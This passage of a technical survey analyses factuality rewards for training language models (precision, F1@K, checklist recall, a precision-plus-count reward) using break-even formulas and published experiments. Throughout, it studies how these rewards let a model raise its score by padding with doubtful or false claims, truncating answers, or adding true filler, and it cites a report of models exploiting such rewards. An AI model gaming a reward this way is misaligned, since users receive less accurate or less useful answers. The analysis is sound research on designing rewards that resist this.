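An extra claim raises expected precision only if its probability of being true, q, is greater than the precision of the answer so far, p. In an answer that is 90% accurate, adding a claim with an 85% chance of being true lowers the expected reward, even though many readers would want that claim.

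The same rule can reward a bad answer for adding claims that are probably false. Min and colleagues found that the precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. When only 16% of a response's claims are supported, adding one that is 80% likely to be false still raises the expected score.

Suppose a model can rank everything it might say by how likely it is to be true, and states its claims in that order, starting with the most likely. Each claim it adds is no more likely to be true than the average of the claims before it, so expected precision never rises. The best answer under this reward is therefore a single claim, unless several tie for most likely, in which case stating more than one of them scores equally well.

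In the example of answers D, A, B and C, each longer answer adds claims that are less accurate than the answer before it. Of the claims that A adds to D, 75% are true, compared with 53% of those that B adds to A and 40% of those that C adds to B. D therefore wins with its single claim. Pairing the answers as Tian and colleagues did gives six pairs, and the shorter answer wins in each. Lin and colleagues' method would keep only the pair of D and C, with D preferred, and would drop that pair too if the two answers' helpfulness ratings were far enough apart.

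Uniform verdict errors do not change the break-even rule. They turn q into a + Jq and p into a + Jp, and if J is positive, a + Jq is larger than a + Jp exactly when q is larger than p.

Errors concentrated on obscure facts do change it. If the verifier's rates for the new claim are a′ and b′, with J′ = 1 − a′ − b′, the break-even probability becomes

$$q^* = \frac{a + Jp - a'}{J'}$$

Suppose an answer consists of well-known facts, for which a and b are both 0.05, and the model could add an obscure claim with a′ = 0.05 and b′ = 0.4. If the answer is 80% accurate, its expected observed precision is 0.77. Adding the obscure claim lowers the expected score even if the model is certain of it, because a true obscure claim passes only 60% of the time. If the answer is 50% accurate, the obscure claim must be at least 82% likely to be true to avoid lowering the expected score, compared with 50% for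 a well-known claim. A verifier that is too lenient about obscure facts has the opposite effect. With a′ = 0.4 and b′ = 0.05, the threshold for the same 50% answer falls to 18%, so the reward favours guessing about things that are hard to check.

Verifiers reject some true claims and accept some false ones. In an example from Zhao, Liu and colleagues' *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because the information is on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts against two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. That verifier was too strict, whereas the GPT-4o version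 that Song and colleagues tested was too lenient. Neither test separates obscure claims from well-known ones, so we don't know how far real verifiers shift the break-even point.

### Why longer answers are less accurate

Truncation raises precision only if the claims left out are less accurate than those kept. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They checked the claims against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

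These declines are small. If claims are evenly spread through the text and the 500-word biography contains everything in the 100-word one, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words are correct. A reader who asked for a full biography would probably want the extra text, but the short version still gets the higher precision reward.

Min and colleagues suggested that later facts are less accurate because early facts, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data, and because early errors lead to further errors. Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing a fact in the first sentence, for example a date of birth, and letting the model continue. The change lowered precision from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence, but only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second. Precision across everything after the first sentence was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% in the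 unaltered version. They also found that an unsupported claim made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), with no significant effect on claims further on. Later sentences depend little on a birth date, so a wrong profession might cause more errors.

The length of the preceding text did not seem to affect precision either. A 200-word section the model wrote about a person's career had a precision of 92.5% after a 100-word section on their early life and 92.3% after one of about 400 words.

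Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less certain details. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words divided between two parts. For the same two topics and total length, dividing the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. The evidence for their explanation is indirect because they could not observe the model's knowledge, and it comes from only one model. If they are right, a model states facts in an order close to the ranking by certainty assumed above, and cutting the end of an answer is an easy way to raise its precision.

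### Short answers that were lucky

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers also favors short ones, even if they are no more accurate. Precision varies more when an answer has fewer claims, so short answers are more likely to get extreme scores, both high and low, and the selection keeps the high ones.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to one prompt, five with 5 claims and five with 40. Every claim has a 60% chance of being marked "supported", independently of the others, so the answers' scores differ only by luck. At least one short answer scores 0.8 or more 87% of the time. A long answer needs 32 supported claims to reach 0.8, and at least one of the five does so only 3% of the time. The highest-scoring answer is therefore a short one about 86% of the time. These short winners have an average score of 0.88, but new answers of the same kind would average 0.60.

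The luck can come from the verdicts or from the claims themselves. A model whose claims are right 60% of the time will occasionally make five correct claims in a row. The chosen answer is then accurate, but training on it teaches the model to be brief and does little to improve its guesses.

Picking the pair with the widest gap instead creates little length bias if all ten answers are equally good, because short answers tend to fill both places, with a lucky one preferred and an unlucky one rejected. The bias appears when long answers are also somewhat less accurate. If each claim has a 70% chance of being supported in the short answers and a 55% chance in the long ones, the rejected answer is long nearly half the time, while the preferred answer is long only about 2% of the time. DPO then trains on many pairs in which a short answer is preferred to a long one and hardly any in which a long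 answer is preferred to a short one.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this account. They sampled ten answers per prompt from a small Llama model, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate it. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The training also taught the model to reason before answering, so selecting for precision may not explain the whole drop in supported claims. When they later trained online with a slightly smoothed version of precision as the reward, supported claims rose.

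Lin and colleagues compared training on pairs of the most and least precise answers with training on all pairs whose precisions differed by at least 0.2. The resulting models had almost the same precision on biographies (44.9% and 45.0%). The pairs were drawn from only four answers, which are less likely to include extreme scores than ten would be, so the effect could be larger in bigger samples.

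### Repairs

FActScore's software penalizes short answers. According to the documentation that Min (2023) published with the code, the penalty lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or roughly two sentences, and users can change the threshold or switch the penalty off. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that without the penalty, an answer whose only claim is correct scores 100%. In the example, the penalty would lower the scores of D and A and leave B and C unchanged. But above the threshold, the break-even rule still applies, so a model has a reason to stop at about ten claims. The penalty also depends on the total number of claims, supported or not, so below the threshold even false claims reduce it. Lin and colleagues switched it off in their evaluation because they expected their separate test of helpfulness to catch answers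 with too little detail.

Chen and colleagues controlled for length when choosing their DPO pairs. From ten answers per prompt, they took the pair with the widest gap in precision, if the gap was more than 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. They explain that accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can learn from the difference in length instead of accuracy. About 3,700 of roughly 4,000 prompts had a suitable pair. The four example answers contain no such pair, so their prompt would be excluded.

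With length matched in this way, DPO raised precision from 55.9% to 67.8% and supported claims from 17.5 to 25.7, so the earlier loss of detail did not continue. But a GPT-4o judge preferred the new model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, down from 51.0% before DPO. Matching lengths does nothing to keep answers relevant or well written, or to teach the model how long an answer should be. It may not even keep the number of claims steady, since *FLAME*'s answers on two datasets grew longer while making fewer claims. It also doesn't remove luck, because the matched pair with the widest score gap still tends to include an answer that the verifier scored too generously.

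Precision also needs a convention for answers with no claims, because 0/0 is undefined. FActScore leaves out answers in which the model declines to respond, so declining doesn't lower a model's score. This can considerably change comparisons between models. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of Min and colleagues' requests and scored 58.3% on the rest. Counting the refusals as zero would lower its score to 50.0%, while InstructGPT, an older model that almost never declined, would stay at about 42%.

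Amatya and colleagues assign a precision of zero to answers with no claims. One model they tested gave such short answers on Alpaca Fact that it averaged 0.1 claims per answer, and its precision was 10.1%. Excluding the answers with no claims would have raised its precision to 78.1%.

Scoring empty answers as zero discourages them in training, but it also penalises justified refusals. A single guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know". For example, if the model knows almost nothing about a person, a guess with a 5% chance of being true has an expected reward of 0.05 under a perfect verifier, compared with zero for declining to answer.

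## Rewarding F1 against a target number of facts

An answer can maximize precision by making a single safe claim. F1@K also penalizes an answer for having fewer than K supported claims, where K is a chosen target. Wei and colleagues introduced the metric in 2024 together with their claim checker SAFE and LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers on 38 topics. They used F1@K to compare finished models, and later work used it as a training signal.

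### From precision and recall to one formula

Recall is the share of the relevant facts that an answer contains. For an open question nobody has the full list of relevant facts, so F1@K puts a number in its place and sets recall to min(S/K, 1). The score is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall, or zero if the answer has no supported claims. It simplifies to

$$F1@K = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2S}{T+K} & \text{if } S \le K \\[2ex] \dfrac{2S}{S+T} & \text{if } S \ge K \end{cases}$$

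Below the target, the score is twice what the answer's precision would be with K more unsupported claims. In a short answer, K makes up most of the denominator, so the score is roughly proportional to the number of supported claims. Above the target, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change the score.

*HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, cites LongFact scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. An answer with 93 supported claims out of 103 would get almost the same two scores, so the drop of nearly 30 points can come from K alone. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, which corresponds to about 39 supported claims per answer.

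The choice of K also decides which of the four example answers wins. With a perfect verifier they score as follows:

| Answer | Supported / all claims | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| A | 4 / 5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | 12 / 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 24 / 50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Each answer ranks first for some K: D at 1, A from 2 to 5, B from 6 to 16, and C from 18 upwards, with B and C tied at 17. At K = 20, the ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking by precision. Standard GRPO would then give advantages of −1.43 to D, −0.43 to A, +0.82 to B and +1.04 to C, so it would most strongly reinforce C, which has 26 false claims.

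### Doubtful claims pay until the target

Suppose an answer is still short of the target and the model considers adding a claim that is true with probability q. Under a perfect verifier the expected score goes from 2S/(T+K) to 2(S+q)/(T+K+1), which is an increase whenever

$$q > \frac{S}{T+K} = \frac{F1@K}{2}$$

The break-even probability is therefore half the answer's current score and can never exceed 0.5. For answer A at K = 20 it is 0.16, so adding a claim that is 80% likely to be false would raise A's expected score. Under a precision reward, the break-even probability would be 0.80.

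This rule is already known in classification. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities gets the best F1 by accepting every item whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Whether to accept an item therefore depends on the other items in its batch. An item with probability 0.1 is worth accepting if it is the most likely one in its batch, but should be rejected in a large batch where everything else has probability 0.5, because the cut-off there is about one third. Similarly, adding a weak claim can raise the expected F1 of a poor answer but not of a good one.

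They also proved that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same probability, maximizes F1 by accepting every item. F1@K can similarly reward longer answers from a model that cannot distinguish its supported claims from its unsupported ones. If such a model has a precision of 16%, like ChatGPT on the most obscure people, its expected score at K = 20 keeps rising until the answer has about 20 supported claims. That takes 125 claims, 105 of them unsupported. The score is then 0.28, compared with 0.18 for an answer of 25 claims with the same precision.

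Once an answer reaches the target, its score depends only on precision, so the break-even probability returns to the answer's precision (the exact value is slightly higher). For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 and K = 20, it jumps from 0.44 to 0.80. The reward therefore favors adding doubtful claims until the answer reaches the target and being selective after that. Ordinary F1 has no such jump, because the number of correct items found can never exceed the number that exist.

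### FactAlign

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) used F1@100 to label a model's own responses as good or bad, then trained the model on them with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs one label per response rather than pairs of responses. For a response y to a prompt x, let r = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. KTO raises σ(β(r − z₀)) for good responses and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for bad ones, where z₀ measures how far the model has moved on average from its starting point. Because the sigmoid function σ flattens out, a response whose probability has already changed a lot has little further effect on training.

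A response counted as good if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75. Amatya and colleagues describe the threshold as the model's own mean, but Huang and Chen fixed it at 0.75, where good and bad labels were about equally common. By the formula, a response with 60 claims or fewer gets the bad label even if every claim is supported. A response with 170 claims, 67 of them unsupported, scores 0.755 and gets the good label. (The recall formula printed in the paper divides all claims by K, but the reported scores fit the usual version with supported claims only.)

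A second loss works on sentences. It treats each sentence as a response to the prompt plus the text before it, and labels it good only if the verifier supports all its claims. This loss had twice the weight of the first. Huang and Chen ran three rounds, each with new prompts and fresh responses from the current model, and mixed in general preference data. GPT-3.5 judged the claims against Wikipedia. The results on LongFact, where they asked the models to give as many details as possible, were:

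| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 |

Most of the Gemma model's gain comes from length. Applied to the averages, the formula gives a score of about 0.64 for the new precision at the old length and about 0.87 for the new length at the old precision, up from 0.62. Supported claims roughly doubled, from about 52 to 108 per answer, but unsupported ones also rose, from about 15 to 28. The Llama model already wrote long answers, and training reduced its unsupported claims from about 34 to 29 while its supported claims rose from about 87 to 104. Both models ended just above the target of 100 supported claims, as the break-even rule would predict, though two models are weak evidence for the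 rule. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, Gemma improved from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10, and the other two hardly changed.

Ablations with a single round of training suggest that the sentence labels kept precision from falling. With both losses, the Gemma model reached an F1@100 of 77.1 and a precision of 78.4%. Without the sentence loss, F1@100 was 73.1 and precision was 73.3%, below the starting model's 77.4%. Training on the general preference data alone gave an F1@100 of 68.9 and a precision of 69.9%, so the response label improved both measures, but not enough to offset the loss of precision from the general data. When the general data was left out, the model began to repeat itself and F1@100 fell to 61.3. Huang and Chen could also trade precision against recall by changing how many responses they labelled by precision and how many by recall.

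Amatya and colleagues later confirmed a gain for the released model but did not obtain one when they retrained it without the general data.

### Verdict errors below the target

A fallible verifier lowers the break-even probability further. An answer with pT true claims has an expected S of aT + JpT, and a further claim adds a + Jq to it. Below the target, the expected score therefore stays the same when

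$$q^* = \frac{pT}{T+K} - \frac{aK}{J\,(T+K)}$$

The first term is the break-even probability under a perfect verifier. The second is a reduction that arises only because the verifier passes some false claims, and it grows with K. For an answer with 28 claims, 14 of them true, and error rates of a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, verifier errors lower the break-even probability from 0.29 to 0.26 at K = 20. At K = 100, they lower it by about half, from 0.11 to 0.06.

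Even a claim that is certainly false pays when q* is negative, which happens when

$$\frac{a}{J} > \frac{pT}{K}$$

With the same error rates, a/J is 0.067, so the condition holds at K = 20 only for answers with at most one true claim, and at K = 100 for answers with up to six. The GPT-4o version of VeriScore is more lenient, and the rates estimated for it earlier, a ≈ 0.40 and b ≈ 0.04, give a/J ≈ 0.71. At K = 100, an answer with 40 true claims and no false ones then has an expected score of 0.55, and adding 100 false claims raises it to 0.65. This value of a comes from claims that human annotators mostly found inconclusive, so outright falsehoods probably pass less often, but a high target clearly needs a strict verifier. As with a count reward, subtracting the group mean does not remove the credit for false claims.

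Random noise is less of a problem than it is for precision, at least in short answers. Below the target, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{Tv}}{T+K}$$

where v is the average error variance per claim. It is largest at T = K, where it equals that of precision. For a five-claim answer with v = 0.115 and K = 20 it is 0.06, compared with 0.15 for precision. Five lucky verdicts lift such an answer to 0.40 at most, so choosing the best of several answers no longer favors short ones that happened to score perfectly.

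The cap at K also turns symmetric noise into a downward bias. Suppose an answer has 40 claims and its expected S is exactly 20, the target. If the verifier passes three claims too few, the score falls from 0.667 to 0.567, but if it passes three too many, the score rises only to 0.730, for an average of 0.648. The expected loss is about 0.01 with the independent errors assumed above, and about 0.025 with a correlation of 0.1 between errors. One supported claim adds about 0.033 at this point, so the bias amounts to less than one claim. Answers far below the target don't have this bias because their score is linear in S, and answers far above it lose very little.

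Noise also makes the jump in the break-even probability more gradual. For this answer, the formulas give 0.38 below the target and 0.60 above it. If S is equally likely to fall above or below the target, the break-even probability is about 0.47, so a model whose expected S is exactly on target still gains from adding some claims that are more likely false than true.

### Who sets the target

According to *HalluLens*, the original recall measure based K on the lengths people prefer. Song and colleagues adopted the formula for VeriScore but set K for each domain to the median number of claims that the tested models produced. Adding a wordy model to the comparison can therefore raise K and lower the scores of all the others. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models in this way moved the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1. The problem would be worse in training if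 the developer took the median from the model itself and kept updating it, since longer answers would raise the target and a higher target would reward longer answers.

Chen and colleagues rejected the metric for this reason. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims an answer could be expected to contain, and they report the number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but this is true only of the uncapped ratio S/K, and the published formula caps recall at 1. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) argue more broadly in *Beyond Precision* that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants, and that it can't be determined from the behavior of other models.

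The objection matters more for training than for ranking models. Suppose three facts fully answer a question. At K = 20, an answer containing only those facts scores 0.26, and adding 17 true filler claims raises the score to 1.0. Even if only half of the 17 are true, the expected score is 0.58. For a question that deserves a hundred facts, the same K rewards caution after the first twenty. Huang and Chen's target of 100 suits prompts that demand every possible detail, but would be a poor choice for ordinary questions. Setting K separately for each prompt would fix the mismatch, but someone would have to estimate it, and even a correct K doesn't specify which facts the answer should contain.

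### A list of expected facts

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF) replaces the number with a list. Before training, the base model answers each prompt eight times. A claim extractor collects the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. The supported ones, minus duplicates and unimportant items, become the checklist for that prompt. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 38 supported claims per prompt shrank to a list of 11. During training, a second model marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it, which gives two rewards:

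$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{contra}}+N_{\text{miss}}} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{contra}}}$$

False claims about anything not on the list would not lower either of these two rewards, so a third reward covers the whole answer. A separate model, trained on supported and refuted claims, scores every claim's truthfulness from 0 to 1 without searching for evidence, and the third reward is the average of these scores. The weights of the three rewards add up to 1. The total reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

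The fixed denominator in R_recall changes the incentive to pad, because a true statement that isn't on the list adds nothing to recall and filler claims no longer count towards a target. Recall treats a contradicted item the same as a missing one, so only the precision term penalizes wrong guesses at listed facts. Suppose an answer already matches 7 of 11 items and contradicts none, and the two terms have equal weight. Leaving the truthfulness term aside, guessing at an eighth item then raises the expected reward if the guess is at least 58% likely to be right. The truthfulness term follows the same break-even rule as precision, so a safe but irrelevant true statement can still raise it.

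Scoring recall against a list also changes the effect of noise. If the matching model wrongly marks a fixed share of the uncovered items as covered, short and long answers that cover the same items gain equally, and subtracting the group mean removes the gain. The size of random errors depends on the length of the list, not the length of the answer. With 11 items and one wrong match in ten, the standard deviation of recall is 0.09, or about one item.

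KLCF's ablations show how the terms conflict. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's results on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles. It also gives the share of the model's LongFact answers that a GPT-4.1 judge preferred to the base model's.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | Recall@32 | Precision | F1@32 | Preferred on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
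| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

The truthfulness reward alone is in effect a precision reward with a softer verifier, and like other precision rewards, it led to responses with less content. With the checklist alone, precision on LongWiki was slightly below the base model's. Combining the two improved precision by 12 points without reducing recall. During the combined run, average checklist recall rose from about 0.4 to 0.75 while responses grew from around 100 tokens to 700.

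However, a simpler reward that combined FActScore's precision with the number of claims came close. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compared it with KLCF, starting from a fine-tuned model. KLCF scored higher on LongWiki (F1@32 of 0.651 compared with 0.610), about the same on LongFact (F1@64 of 0.692 and 0.685), and slightly lower on Factory, a set of hard prompts (0.242 and 0.247). The judge preferred KLCF's answers to the fine-tuned model's more often on both LongFact and Factory. On these figures, the list modestly improves quality, and its clearest advantage is speed. After about 20 hours of preparation, a KLCF training step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 for a FActScore reward.

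### Errors in the list itself

A list can omit relevant facts. KLCF's list contains only facts that the base model stated across eight attempts and Wikipedia confirmed, so a correct fact that the model rarely mentions earns no recall. In a variant of the reward where the truthfulness model scored only the claims that the list did not cover, F1@64 on LongFact fell from 0.733 to 0.714. The change should have reduced noise, and the paper attributes the drop to gaps in the lists. The variant also gives full marks to an answer with nothing outside the list, which may have discouraged further detail and could explain part of the drop.

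A false item on the list does more harm than a false verdict on a single answer. It rewards every answer to the prompt that repeats the falsehood, so taking more samples doesn't average out the error. The model that matches answers to lists also makes mistakes, and was right in 73 of 81 English test cases.

On a test set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the 14-billion-parameter version of the truthfulness model had an accuracy of 83.5% and an F1 of 0.842. If that F1 refers to the supported claims, a is about 0.21 and b about 0.12, so J is about 0.67. The model's training set left out claims for which Wikipedia had too little information, which were more than four times as common as refuted claims. The model still has to score such claims when it is used to compute the reward.

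### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues build the list from outside sources, so it doesn't depend on what a model already says. They retrieve documents for the question, extract facts from them and merge near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they add them with chosen weights to get an importance wₖ. Recall becomes

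$$\text{Recall}_w = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k c_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

where cₖ is 1 if the answer covers fact k and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a person's profession then costs more than leaving out a minor award.

They used this to evaluate six models, not to train them, but one comparison is relevant to padding. On LongFact, where the lists averaged 7.4 facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per listed fact, or about 60 per answer, while GPT-4o mini made 5.2, or about 38 per answer. Flash-Lite's unweighted recall was only slightly higher (44.4% compared with 42.6%), and its precision was lower (28.6% compared with 38.6%). The two models differ in more than length, so this is only a rough indication of how little extra claims gain against a fixed list.

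Jafari and colleagues conclude that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list, and that models have much higher precision than recall. The second conclusion fits their other two datasets, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The precision figures also depend heavily on the retrieved documents. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 8.0% on biographies in their tests and 25.9% in Chen and colleagues' tests, which searched the web for each claim separately.

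In a training reward, importance weights would discourage filler even more, but they would also add noise. If two of ten facts have weight 1 and the other eight have weight 0.25, the formula for the effective number of criteria gives 6.4, so matching errors average out only as well as they would over 6.4 equally weighted facts. Wrong importance ratings would also push every answer to a prompt towards the same wrong emphasis, and comparing the answers with each other would not remove that error.

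## Rewarding precision together with the number of supported claims

A developer could avoid choosing a target K by setting the reward to the number of supported claims, R = S, but this would not discourage padding. A new claim that is true with probability q raises the expected count by a + Jq, which is never negative, so the break-even probability is zero. Under a perfect verifier, fifty guesses that each have a 2% chance of being true earn the same expected reward as one certain fact. Among the four example answers, C gets the highest reward because it has 24 supported claims, and its 26 false claims do not lower that reward.

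Checklist training has a similar weakness when the reward only measures how much of the checklist a response covers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that models exploit such a reward, and adds a precision objective that requires each part of a response to be both correct and necessary. This is stricter than requiring correctness alone because it also excludes true statements that are filler.

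Chen and colleagues combine precision with a damped count of supported claims and a relevance check. They call their method the first online reinforcement learning recipe for long-form factuality.

### Three terms

For a response in the required format, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

where W is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to the base model's own, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. A response that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer with the right markers gets −1. The verifier checks only the answer, so the model can consider doubtful facts in its reasoning at no cost. One of the handwritten examples that Chen and colleagues used to elicit this reasoning does exactly that. It wonders who discovered the Pech Merle cave, comes up with some names, and leaves them out of the answer because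 it isn't sure of them.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This is the same as adding one unsupported claim to every answer. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the term equals PT/(T+1), where P is precision and T is the number of claims, so at equal precision it favors the answer with more claims. The preference is strong for very short answers and almost disappears for long ones. An answer with no errors scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.83 with five, 0.95 with twenty and 0.98 with fifty.

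The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each supported claim add less than the one before. The first supported claim adds 0.69λ and the thirtieth adds 0.03λ. Doubling a large number of supported claims adds about 0.69λ, which equals about seven percentage points of precision when λ = 0.1 and less than one when λ = 0.01.

The third term is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The judge is the base model, which writes its own answer to the question and then decides which of the two answers is better. Its instructions are not to verify facts or let length influence its decision. With μ = 0.1, winning this comparison adds as much reward as a ten-point increase in precision.

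### The break-even probability with a log count

Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the model considers adding one that the verifier will support with probability q. The expected change in the first term is

$$\frac{S+q}{T+2} - \frac{S}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+2}\left(q - \frac{S}{T+1}\right)$$

The second term rises by λ[log(2+S) − log(1+S)] if the verifier supports the claim, and this is close to λ/(1+S) unless S is very small. Setting the total expected change to zero gives

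$$q^* = \frac{S/(T+1)}{1 + \lambda\,\dfrac{T+2}{1+S}}$$

For S = 23 and T = 45, roughly the averages for the base model in these experiments, the break-even probability is 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.49 at λ = 0.01 and 0.42 at λ = 0.1. For a long answer with precision P, it is about P²/(P + λ), which is lower than P by slightly less than λ. The log count therefore makes the model a little less selective at any length, without the jump that F1@K has at its target.

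Even without the log count, the added 1 in the denominator changes which answer scores highest. If a model's most reliable claim is 95% likely to be true, the next is 90% likely, and so on in steps of five points, plain precision is highest with a single claim. S/(T+1) is highest with five claims, and adding the log count with λ = 0.1 raises the best number to seven.

With a perfect verifier and no relevance term, the four example answers score as follows:

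| Answer | Supported / all claims | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 / 1 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| A | 4 / 5 | 0.667 | 0.683 | 0.828 |
| B | 12 / 20 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.828 |
| C | 24 / 50 | 0.471 | 0.503 | 0.792 |

The added 1 alone moves D from first place under plain precision to third. A and B are nearly tied at λ = 0.1. Above that, B leads until C overtakes it at about 0.15. Even at λ = 0.1, C scores above the group's mean of 0.754, so the update would reinforce an answer that is more than half false. The relevance term can also change the order. At λ = 0, B would move just ahead of A if the judge preferred B, but not A, to the base model's answer.

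Verifier errors hardly affect the break-even rule for the precision term, but they amplify the effect of the log count. In a long answer with a true precision of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the break-even probability is 0.42 under a perfect verifier, 0.39 with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, and 0.34 with the lenient rates estimated earlier for VeriScore (a ≈ 0.40, b ≈ 0.04). With those lenient rates, adding a claim that is certainly false raises the expected reward only if less than about 15% of the answer is true, whereas it would always raise a reward based on the bare count.

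The logarithm also keeps random noise small. With 50 claims and the first pair of error rates, independent verdict errors give a bare count a standard deviation of 2.4 claims, but the log term at λ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The judge may be the larger source of noise because it gives only one yes-or-no verdict per answer, so its errors can't average out within an answer. If that verdict is a coin toss on closely matched answers, the judge term at μ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as precision has with 50 claims.

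### Training and results

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. They did this work because reasoning models did worse on factuality. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision on their benchmarks, while its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 55.0%.

They first tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of real conversations, but too many poor prompts got through, so they had another model write 7,000 questions based on two sets of examples, one from real users and one from LongFact. A typical question is how saltwater intrusion barriers protect freshwater aquifers. They used 3,000 of the questions for the supervised stage described earlier and the other 4,000 for a single pass of reinforcement learning. Sampling and training used 40 GPUs, and the verifier used another 32.

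The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the headline results come from rewarding precision and relevance, without the log count. The table compares this model with the base model. Factory and FactBench are collections of difficult prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
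|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory (hard) | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench (hard) | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Reported average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every benchmark. The number of supported claims rose less evenly. It hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA, and Factory alone accounts for about two fifths of the total increase. The six base-model figures average 24.1, not 23.5, which would make the increase 20% instead of the reported 23%. Factory is the only benchmark on which the judge preferred the base model more often than not, possibly because the trained model filled gaps in its knowledge of these hard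 topics with safer, more general facts.

Chen and colleagues give both models' answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York as an example. The base model's answer includes a made-up riot at the hospital in 1839 and lists the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among its psychiatrists. The trained model's answer leaves out these errors and adds correct details, such as the street address. But it also gives the hospital's founding date of 1736 twice and includes the claim that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties", which is true of most large hospitals.

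The DPO model described earlier, trained offline on length-matched pairs, had almost the same precision but a much lower win rate. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of online training, because the DPO pairs contained no relevance signal. Online training on the first term alone is a closer comparison, and it beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate.

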